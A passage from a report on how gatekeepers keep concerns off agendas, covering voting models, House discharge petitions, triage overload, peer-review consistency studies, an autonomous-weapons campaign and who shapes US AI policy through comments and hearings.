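In a later experiment, *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) compared committees under simple majority rule and under a closed rule, which restricts the proposals that members can put to a vote. Under both rules, the committees' choices were fairly close to the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition with enough votes under the rules would want to overturn. This suggests that theorists can predict reasonably well how a change of procedure will affect a small committee's choices, at least when they know what its members want.

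In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy let chairs decide the order in which a committee voted on a known series of proposals. The chairs used this power in their own favour, and members traded votes in ways that helped the early proposals. Members punished the chairs only weakly for favouring themselves, because chairs returned other people's support more often than ordinary members did. A chair who returns favours may therefore keep control of an agenda for a long time without much complaint.

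### Blocking without a right to block

Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005) argue in *Gatekeeping* that political scientists have modelled a power that hardly exists, the sole right to keep a subject from coming up for decision. They surveyed government institutions and found that written rules granting this right were "rare or nonexistent". They also argue that a body designing its own rules would have little reason to create such a right, because an ordinary veto would be better.

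For example, suppose that on the line from 0 to 10 the existing policy is 2 and the gatekeeper favours 3. He keeps the gate shut because opening it would move the policy to 6, so the policy stays at 2. If he instead has a veto over the committee's final proposal, the committee can safely discuss the subject and offer him 3.9. He accepts because 3.9 is slightly closer to 3 than 2 is, and the median member gains almost two points, so both are better off than with the gate closed.

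On paper, no committee of the US House of Representatives can block a bill that a determined majority wants to bring to the floor. House committees seem to be gatekeepers of the kind that Crombez and colleagues call rare, because they generally don't have to report on the bills they receive and can normally kill a bill by doing nothing. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* describes how a majority of members can sign a petition to force a bill to the floor without the committee's report.

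Cox and McCubbins reply in *Setting the Agenda* that this matters little in practice, because appealing to the whole House is usually too much work. A chair can decline to schedule hearings, a committee can fail to report a bill, and the speaker can delay one. Members can in principle appeal each of these choices, but an appeal may take a series of votes and a lot of their time. Cox and McCubbins compare the belief that a majority can always get its way to economic arguments that assume bargaining takes no time or effort. They think that in a busy legislature a cartel, in this case the majority party, naturally gains control of the agenda. The party's senior members hold the offices that allocate time.

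Their argument can be applied to the example on the line. Suppose the effort of overriding the gatekeeper is as bad for the median member as losing two points of policy. She will override him if the existing policy is 2, because she gains four points, but not if it is 5, because she gains only one. The gatekeeper can then keep any policy from 4 up to 6 in place, although he has no right to block changes to it. Rules that let a minority put an item on the agenda work by reducing the effort needed to override him.

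Members can sometimes overcome the obstacles to a discharge petition. In the Congress that began in 2025, eight petitions had gathered enough signatures and six of the measures had passed the House by the time the Washington Examiner published *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*. Each petition needed the Democrats to unite and a handful of Republicans to break with their leaders, which was easier than usual because the Republican majority was so small. One petition forced a vote in late 2025 on releasing government files about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* quotes a Republican, Nancy Mace, who thought that leaders had provoked another petition, on health insurance subsidies, by refusing to allow any amendments to their own bill.

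If Cox and McCubbins are right, bills that most of the majority party opposes should rarely pass, because the party's leaders keep them off the floor. When such a bill does pass, political scientists say the party has been rolled. Cox and McCubbins find that the majority party has controlled the House agenda this way since 1890, when the House adopted new rules under Speaker Thomas Reed.

But a low number of rolls doesn't prove that anyone is blocking. Suppose existing policies are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the House votes on every one and moves it to 6. A majority party whose median member favours 3 would be rolled on 60% of the bills. If its median member favours 5.5, it would be rolled on only 10%, even without blocking any bills, because it agrees with the House about nearly everything.

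Cases where the rules change but the members stay much the same are more informative. In *Party power or preferences*, Cox, Kousser and McCubbins found two such cases in American state legislatures. Majority parties were rolled less often, and minority parties more often, when the majority's leaders controlled the agenda. The effects were smaller than Cox and McCubbins's theory might suggest, but they were in the direction it predicts, and differences in members' opinions can't easily explain them.

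Gatekeepers may also block bills for nonpartisan reasons. Thieme (2021), in *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, found evidence of partisan blocking in the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly, but couldn't tell partisan from nonpartisan explanations in the other cases. Gatekeeping wasn't always mostly partisan where party institutions were strong. For a safety institution, this means that a manager's power to stop reports that threaten a launch is weak evidence that she uses it to do so.

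### Overload with no ill will

A shortage of staff time can also keep sound concerns off an agenda, even when nobody wants to block them. Suppose a safety body receives 10,000 submissions in a year, of which 20 are sound. A quick triage correctly flags 80% of the sound ones (16) and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 9,980 (499). Staff have time to read only 200 of these 515, which they choose at random. Each flagged submission then has a 39% chance of being read, so staff will read about 6 of the 20 sound submissions, along with 194 unsound ones.

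The triage is rather good. If staff had chosen 200 submissions at random from the original pile, they would have read, on average, less than one sound submission every two years. The triage still does badly because sound submissions are so rare that, even with a 5% error rate, the unsound ones it passes far outnumber them. Of the 14 sound submissions that staff miss, the triage rejects only 4, and the other 10 are still in the queue at the end of the year.

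Doubling the number of readings or halving the false alarms would improve recall more than catching the 4 sound submissions that triage rejects. Either change would raise the number of sound submissions that staff read from 6 to 12, and halving the false alarms might be much cheaper than doubling the readings. A triage that caught all 20, with the same rate of false alarms, would raise the number only to about 8. If the number of weak submissions doubled, staff would read only about 3 of the 20.

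To an outsider, this process could easily look like suppression. Each well-founded submission has a 69% chance of going unread. If three engineers each sent in a well-founded report that would embarrass the same company, there is about a one-in-three chance that staff would read none of them, even though nobody meant to protect the company.

It is just as easy to mistake deliberate avoidance for a lack of time. Suppose that 10 of the 20 sound submissions threaten a product launch, and that staff quietly avoid reading those. They will then read about 3 sound submissions instead of 6, and can truthfully say that they had time for only 200 of 515. If the body had kept the unread submissions, an auditor could catch this by checking which kinds staff read. If staff chose at random, there would be only about a 2% chance that they read none of the 10 threatening ones.

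### Assumptions that fail in safety bodies

The voting models assume that people know what they want and what each option will bring. The gatekeeper at 3, for example, knows exactly what will happen if the gate is opened. A clerk with a report on agent memory usually doesn't know whether it is a threat to anyone, and may need an expert to tell her whether it is true. The models therefore describe well how people exclude issues that threaten their interests, but they don't cover cases where people exclude an issue because they judge it false or harmless.

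Many of them also assume majority voting. In an AI company, an executive can usually decide alone, and one person with consistent preferences won't cycle between options as the three-member committee did. Standards committees work by consensus. If members' favourites run from 3 to 9 and any member can block a change, the committee can't change any existing policy between 3 and 9, because every move makes someone worse off. A gatekeeper who likes the existing policy then has little need to keep proposals off the agenda. The outcome is more likely to depend on who writes the first draft and what happens if the committee fails to agree.

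In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the fallback and the agenda setter can't change it, but an AI company can often choose its own. If the model will go on sale on the planned date unless someone stops it, a manager can avoid a three-week test by letting the time for it run out.

Most of these models leave out the fact that outsiders can sometimes go elsewhere. The hospital engineer could send her report to a second institute, but if thousands of other people do the same, each institute will have more to read and the same number of readers. The overload calculation also treats the 10,000 submissions as fixed, but people who hear that most reports go unread may send several copies, exaggerate the danger, or stop writing. Triage can't make up for reports that are never sent, and experts with other things to do might well be among the first to stop sending them.

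## Field studies of gatekeepers in science, firms and campaigns

For a week in February 1949, the wire editor of a newspaper in the American Midwest kept every news agency story he decided not to print, instead of throwing them away as usual. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he wrote on each story why he had rejected it. David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1964, first published in 1950) calls him Mr Gates. The stories gave White a record of what a gatekeeper turned away and why, which students of nondecisions usually lack.

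Mr Gates printed about a tenth of what he received. White stressed how subjective his choices were. Mr Gates marked stories "propaganda", disliked reports of suicides, and admitted to a prejudice against the Catholic Church. But White's own count suggests that lack of space mattered at least as much. Mr Gates wrote 423 times that a story wasn't worth reporting and 640 times that he had no room for it. He cited lack of room more often as the evening went on, and by eleven o'clock a story that might have made the front page at eight had little chance.

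The editor's notes are an imperfect guide to his reasons. One evening, all three news agencies sent him a story in which a cardinal criticised press coverage of a trial. He called one version propaganda, marked another both "no space" and "pure propaganda", and wrote only that he would pass on the last. A researcher who saw only the words "no space" would have thought he lacked room for the story, when in fact he disliked it. White also studied only one editor, for one week. When Walter Gieber studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin in 1956, he found them passive, with little critical interest in what the agencies sent.

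White couldn't tell whether the rejected stories deserved to appear. Researchers who study science have an advantage, because other journals often publish rejected papers, whose later citations give some idea of what the first journal missed.

### What leading medical journals turned down

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the remaining 946. The leading journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and their editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

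Chance alone could easily have produced this result. The journals accepted 62 papers, less than 8% of those that were eventually published. If acceptance were unrelated to later citations, the 62 would include only about one of the top 14 on average, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that they included none. The number of desk rejections among the top 14 is also not very surprising, since editors desk-rejected more than 70% of all the manuscripts. The journals failed to pick out the most influential papers, but the figures don't show that the journals were hostile to such work.

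Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the 62 accepted papers drew more citations on average than the 757 that appeared elsewhere. This is the main evidence in the gatekeepers' defence. Some of the difference may arise because papers in famous journals have more readers. But the gatekeepers' opinions also predicted citations among the papers that appeared elsewhere, where those that editors had sent to reviewers before rejecting them were cited more than those rejected without review.

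*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* largely avoids the problem of prestige by comparing rejected papers with other papers in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected papers drew 40% as many citations as that journal's median paper, so the journals that rejected them seem usually to have had good reason.

Citations are an imperfect measure of value. An editor whose readers are practising doctors may be right to reject an excellent laboratory study, even if it later collects thousands of citations. Timing also affects citation counts. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, whose research Nesvisky (2016) summarises, found that highly novel papers have less impact at first and more later. A researcher who counts citations too early will therefore think that gatekeepers were right to reject some papers that later prove important.

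### Two committees, the same papers

Siler and colleagues suggest that selective journals may be more likely to reject unconventional work. These journals may also make many random errors. The simplest way to measure random errors is to have two groups judge the same papers without knowing about each other. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice.

In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

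The chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, much as in 2014, so growth doesn't seem to have made reviewing noisier. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviewing at ICLR, another AI conference, and checks its method against both experiments. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation reproduces the 2021 disagreement at NeurIPS.

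Much of this noise comes from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal view of the paper. After they removed generosity, the shared view of quality and the personal view each explained about half of the remaining variation in scores. But several disagreements in 2021 had a right answer, because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

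The rate of disagreement allows a rough estimate of how much noise alone reduces recall. Suppose that 200 of the 882 papers deserved a place, that each committee accepted 200, and that the committees made mistakes independently. If each accepted 136 of the deserving papers and 64 of the other 682, they would disagree about 203 papers, as the real committees did. Recall would be 68%, so each committee would reject nearly a third of the deserving papers without any bias against them.

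The 2021 chairs asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who seemed more favourable, which may have skewed the results.

A comparison of two committees can't detect mistakes that both of them make. Cortes and Lawrence imagine committees that choose papers by counting their references. Such committees would agree perfectly, but their choices would be worthless. If some mistakes are unavoidable, Cortes and Lawrence would rather have inconsistent ones, so that no type of paper always loses. The same reasoning supports choosing between borderline cases by lot.

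Being more selective made the choices more arbitrary. The 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only 3 papers were on both lists. A company's release panel with time for only three of several hundred concerns may have the same problem. Its members could be fairly good at discarding weak concerns and still choose almost at random among the rest.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also counted how often reviewers flagged a paper for ethical review, which is closer to a safety body's work than choosing good papers is. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only 3 in common. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many papers both sets missed. The first set caught 3 of the 22 papers the second set flagged, or about 14%. If it caught the same share of all the papers that deserved a flag, there were about 170 such papers, and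 most of them got no flag.

With an overlap of only 3, that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and unnecessary flags would make it too high. But a safety institute could use the same method by having two teams independently screen the same reports. The overlap between their choices would help it estimate how many sound reports neither team had picked.

### The penalty for new ideas

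Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for errors that reviewers share. They worked with an American medical school that was inviting short research proposals on hormone-related diseases. They recruited 142 of its researchers, some from outside the field, and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

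To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords. They calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, the author's publication record and features of the text. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

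Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave unfamiliar ideas lower scores, but that these scores were no more scattered. If unfamiliar ideas had only made evaluators less certain, the scores would have been more scattered but no lower on average. Averaging reduces noise but does not remove a penalty that all evaluators share. After allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators, individual scores typically varied by 1.7 points. An average of 14 such scores would vary by less than half a point, but if all 14 evaluators marked down an unfamiliar idea by 2.67 points, the average would also fall by 2.67 points.

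Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal but could not randomise how novel it was, so their experiment is weaker evidence about novelty than a fully randomised one would be. They had the data to make their adjustments for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Without the adjustments, the penalty for novelty was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. They also concede that highly novel proposals might be less promising on average, in which case evaluators were right to score them lower.

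The study found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests. An evaluator who feared competition might be hardest on proposals that were both novel and close to her own work, but no such pattern appeared. This doesn't rule out self-interest, because the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a difference of a point or two. Evaluators also couldn't see authors' names, which made it harder to favour friends or punish rivals.

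The random assignment gives much firmer evidence about expertise. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, and the closest evaluators scored about a point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults, and found signs that they were better at telling good proposals apart. If the hospital engineer's report reached the company's leading specialist in agent memory, the specialist might judge it more harshly than a generalist would, but also more accurately.

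In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Kevin Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 experiments on working systems of peer review. Boudreau concludes that reviewers are more reliable at removing unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and rejects the view that peer review is highly ineffective. The 2014 NeurIPS papers fit this pattern. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores were weakly related to later citations among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones. This may be partly because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relation harder to see. Even so, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

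### More suggestions, narrower attention

Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant Search, Narrow Attention*, found that organisations tend to attend to the outside suggestions closest to what they already know, even though companies that ask the public for ideas usually say they want ones their own staff wouldn't think of. This tendency grows stronger as the number of suggestions increases. In his summary of the research, the organisational scholar Henrich Greve explains that when a firm has too many ideas to consider, an unfamiliar one has to be exceptional for the firm to use it.

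An organisation can therefore defeat its own purpose by publicising its suggestion box. INSEAD's *Crowdsourcing is not a numbers game*, Piezunka's own account of the work, warns that a large pool of suggestions strains an organisation's attention and that the most innovative ones suffer as a result.

This complicates the earlier overload calculation, which assumed that staff who can't read every report choose at random which ones to read. If they choose familiar ones, a shortage of time will hurt unusual concerns most. A clerk with ten minutes left can deal with a report about a known jailbreak, but a report about an agent that confuses its own notes with staff instructions might take her all afternoon. An auditor might then suspect staff of protecting someone when they had left the most awkward reports unread only to save time.

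Familiar suggestions may also deserve more attention, because a firm knows how to carry them out and may already have learned that some unfamiliar ones don't work. A record of which suggestions got attention doesn't show which ones deserved it, so the research is better evidence of how crowding changes a firm's choices than of how many good ideas the firm loses.

An organisation could also respond to overload by limiting how much each person may send. If a safety institute accepted no more than two reports a month from anyone, the hospital engineer could still send hers, but a researcher who had found ten separate faults could not report the last of them until the fifth month.

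Such a limit would apply regardless of a report's subject or quality, so it couldn't directly favour familiar ideas. But it would restrict a researcher with three sound reports as much as one with three bad ones, and it wouldn't curb growth in the number of people who each send one or two.

### How a campaign against autonomous weapons began

International campaigns have gatekeepers too. Someone who wants governments to ban a weapon usually needs the support of a few well-known organisations, such as Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross. If one of them takes up a cause, smaller groups and diplomats are more likely to take it seriously.

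The political scientist Charli Carpenter examined how these organisations choose their causes in *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She followed campaigns on three subjects: compensation for civilians harmed in lawful attacks, infant male circumcision, and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), she and three colleagues held focus groups with staff from organisations at the centre of the network. The participants mentioned many influences on their choices, including the political climate and the qualities of the person promoting a cause. But when they discussed particular causes, they mostly talked about the nature of the issue and relations among the organisations.

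People were criticizing autonomous weapons several years before there was a campaign against them. The roboticist Noel Sharkey was warning about them in the press by 2007, and in 2009 he and three other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The leading humanitarian groups didn't take up the issue until 2012.

Weapons campaigners had understandable reasons for the delay. Until 2008, many were busy with a treaty to ban cluster munitions. Fully autonomous weapons had no known victims who could testify, and the subject sounded like science fiction. The delay therefore looks like a mix of exclusion by capacity and exclusion by judgement. The lack of victims can't be the whole explanation, though, because governments had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them on the battlefield.

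In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the following April a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By the end of 2013, governments had agreed to discuss these weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Scientists had made similar arguments for years without securing such an agreement.

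This sequence fits Carpenter's account, but it is only one case, and it coincided with growing public argument about American drone strikes. The Pentagon also issued its own policy on autonomy in weapons in the same month as the Human Rights Watch report. The case has one advantage over most success stories, which is that Carpenter was already studying autonomous weapons while the leading groups were ignoring them, so she didn't choose it because the campaign had succeeded.

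Governments began talks in 2014, and a group of government experts has met since 2017, but by 2024 there was still no treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The humanitarian groups held up the issue for perhaps five years, counting from Sharkey's early warnings, and governments have held it up for much longer. The convention works by consensus, so a few reluctant governments could delay what most others wanted. In practice, the campaign had to get past the humanitarian groups, but doing so gave it no power over the governments that had to agree.

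### When a concern gets only one chance

Scientists can usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Other journals published 80% of the papers that the three medical journals rejected. If a deserving paper has a 68% chance of acceptance by each committee, as in the NeurIPS estimate, and committees err independently, it has a 97% chance of being accepted within three attempts. Three attempts also raise a weak paper's chance from about 9% to 26%. But if every committee shares the same prejudice against a paper, resubmitting it doesn't improve its chances.

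The hospital engineer has far fewer places to send her report than a scientist has to send a paper. Other institutes might test the model, but normally only the company that built it can delay its release. If the company's reviewers were as inconsistent as a NeurIPS committee and she reported the problem once, a sound report would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being rejected by chance. Unlike a scientist, who needs publications for her career, the engineer already has a job and may gain nothing by reporting the problem again.

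Research grants may be a closer comparison than journals. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects they fail to get funding for. Many of those projects may have deserved to end, but this is hard to check because an abandoned project produces no papers to cite. Siler and colleagues had the same problem with the 189 manuscripts they couldn't match to a published paper. Most concerns that a safety body rejects would likewise leave no later record.

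Most reviewers in these studies had little to lose from accepting a paper or proposal, and many didn't know who had written it. A manager deciding whether to pass on a report that could delay her own product is in a very different position. The noise in reviewers' judgments and their preference for familiar ideas probably carry over to safety bodies, because both arise even among experts with no obvious stake in the outcome. Gatekeepers in safety bodies would also keep out concerns that threaten their own interests, and research on anonymous papers gives little idea of how much exclusion this would add.

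Journal reviewers usually judge whether a result is plausible without trying to reproduce it, but a safety institute with access to the model could run the engineer's three-week test and find out whether she was right. It can't do that for every report, so someone has to choose which ones to test, with little more information than a journal editor has when first screening a paper. The evidence from science suggests that this person would correctly discard most of the hopeless reports but be less reliable with a report about a problem they had never seen before, especially on a busy day.

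## Comments, hearings and interviews on who shapes US AI policy

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final version. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. If the agency disregards the comments, a court can find the rule arbitrary.

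The agency must also answer significant comments. Courts long treated this requirement as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, but about ten years ago the Supreme Court described it as a procedure that the Act itself requires (Levin 2025, Yale Law Journal Forum). A duty to respond is a rule that obliges an institution to answer a submission with reasons.

This duty begins only when an agency proposes a rule, and the agency chooses the subject. If no agency has proposed a rule on long tests for AI agents, the hospital engineer from the invented case has nothing to comment on. Agencies can also make exceptions. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes interim final rules, which take effect before anyone can comment. Many federal consultations on AI are only requests for information, in which an agency asks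 questions without proposing a rule, and the Act doesn't oblige the agency to answer the replies.

### Who supplies the evidence

Companies might gain control over a regulator's decisions by sending it large amounts of complex information, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on AI. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies publish their notices, and chose 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request for information. Each docket had to be closely related to AI and to have led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The study therefore leaves out consultations that led to no response, which may be where outsiders' concerns disappeared most completely.

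The 40 dockets received 13,698 comments, of which Tran and colleagues kept 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and sorted them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter, allowing for the length of each comment and for differences between dockets and organisations.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | Expected citations at typical length |
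|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. A company may therefore submit a comment with few sources and leave the legal argument to its trade association.

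Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support for information capture. But they compared comments of equal length, and information capture depends partly on volume. In their model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many citations. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group (709). And a company could fill thirty pages with claims about its own system, which outsiders can't check, without citing anything.

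The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated informal meetings with officials. This doesn't contradict the findings on AI, because a detailed comment can have few citations.

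Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters did so, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (55%). These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. If repeated self-citation is a means of information capture, a few organisations of several kinds are using it, rather than industry as a whole.

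About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, although the paper's discussion says that businesses refer to their own research most often. Preprints, which have not yet been through peer review, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities. The method probably misses some business self-citations, because it identifies authors' employers more reliably for research articles than for websites, which businesses cite most.

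### The short comments

Tran and colleagues dropped 10,452 comments, about three-quarters of the total, because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals sent 8,327 of these. The researchers did not know who sent the other 2,125, but 2,024 of them were form comments, in which many people send much the same text.

The two-page rule is reasonable for studying citations, since a paragraph rarely contains any. But short comments from individuals made up at least 61% of everything the agencies received, and the results don't show what those people wanted. The paper reproduces two nearly identical comments objecting to a copyright exception for AI companies, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner with clients in entertainment. The second adds no evidence to the first, but an official who reads both learns that more than one person is worried. The rule could also exclude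 a new safety concern, since the hospital engineer could describe what her agents did in a single page.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) includes individuals in its count of commenters. Its American case is a request for comment on open model weights, which let anyone download and run an AI model. The request drew 326 comments, 241 from individuals and only 30 from firms. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had responded to what people told them, and they found the same in Australian and Colombian consultations. But people who answer a federal notice are not representative of the public, so officials had good reason not to treat the comments as votes.

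According to *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025), individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send very long ones that seem aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. An official has to get through both kinds to find a comment like the engineer's.

### When an agency answers but changes nothing

Commenters who supply the most evidence don't necessarily have the most influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses sent a larger share of the comments. These rules long predate current AI policy, but if the pattern still holds, the universities and civil society groups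 that cite the most evidence may have the least influence on policy.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analyses 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, comparing what agencies acknowledge with what they change. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy.

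The two-thirds figure is not a failure rate, because some comments support the proposal as it stands and others are wrong. An agency that explains why it rejected a mistaken comment has done its job. The remaining third does not measure influence either, because the agency might have changed the text anyway.

The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* studies rules with large economic effects. It counts issues instead of citations and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but much less often when the comment was about substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis received far more detailed answers than others but rarely changed the policy, as Love's explanation would predict.

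Agencies revise much of what they propose, including parts that drew no comments. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* states its main finding in its title. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched comments to individual obligations in EPA rules, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But the difference was smaller among obligations within the same rule and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

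Fan and Yao think the inequality arises before the agency responds to anyone. A proposed rule can contain hundreds of obligations, and a commenter needs time and expertise to work out which ones matter. Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it, so their comparison of the two groups is tentative. Their explanation is still plausible, and it would apply to the engineer, who knows a lot about agent memory but probably nothing about how federal rules are drafted.

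Studies that start from a published proposal also miss whatever the agency left out because it expected objections. If officials had considered a three-week test and dropped it for fear of a lawsuit, the docket would not show it, much as Gary's council records would have shown little of US Steel's influence.

### What experts said in interviews

Private lobbying doesn't appear in a docket either, so for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people who had observed it closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at American civil society organisations and four with people at European or British ones. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

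Interviewers showed experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence through academics in 10, and information management, such as withholding or selectively sharing information, in 9. Only one expert discussed companies flooding officials with information.

One interviewee described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which AI risks matter most. Another thought the focus on generated text and images drew attention away from police, military and surveillance uses. Several worried that companies' voluntary safety commitments had become the starting point for regulation.

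Wei and colleagues use "agenda-setting" to mean any attempt to emphasise some problems over others, including ordinary persuasion. This is broader than "agenda control" as this report uses it, so the 15 interviews can't be counted as 15 accounts of a company keeping a question from a decision. The paper also describes its counts in two ways, as interviews in which experts called a channel important and as interviews that discussed it.

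Interviews can reveal channels that leave no public record, but they can't show how often companies use those channels or whether they work. The list probably prompted some of the answers. People in a small field also read the same articles and go to the same events, so 15 of them may agree without having reached their views independently. Officials with little technical expertise may listen to companies partly because they have few other people to ask.

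Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although the classic theory of capture holds that established firms use regulation to keep out rivals.

### Witnesses and state committees

Congressional hearings leave a record of who had access. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. It labels eight as technology industry alone, three as a mixture of industry and research, and two as formerly in industry. Industry's share could therefore be between 38% and 62%, depending on whether the last two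 groups are counted. The higher figure includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives and is not really a company representative.

According to Leach, industry witnesses presented AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and important to American leadership, and senators took up these ideas. For example, Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA both described AI as a genie already out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the image from Dally's testimony. The largest estimate of AI's benefits that Leach quotes, $14 quadrillion, came from an academic, Stuart Russell.

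Leach was looking for assumptions that serve industry, guided partly by Lukes's theory that power can shape what people want. The paper illustrates each assumption with quotations but doesn't count how often witnesses or senators expressed it or disagreed with it. The quotations are good evidence that companies and senators talked about AI in similar ways, but weak evidence that the senators learned to do so from the companies.

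State governments have also set up committees to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the 18 reports these committees had published and found that the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. None mentioned the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research documents they used for comparison. Only three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents.

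The comparison is uneven because the research documents were specifically about classifying AI risks. Even so, the state reports were more likely than the research to mention opaque systems and AI that works worse for some groups. The committees' instructions may explain part of the difference. Eleven committees set out to promote economic growth and ten to improve government services. A committee asked how a state agency should use chatbots has little reason to discuss AI systems with goals of their own.

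### The option of slowing down

Migineishvili and colleagues add in their discussion, without giving a count, that the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption was "largely absent" from the reports. At least one report, New Jersey's, did consider waiting. It acknowledges that some people would rather understand generative AI better before adopting it, but says "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay".

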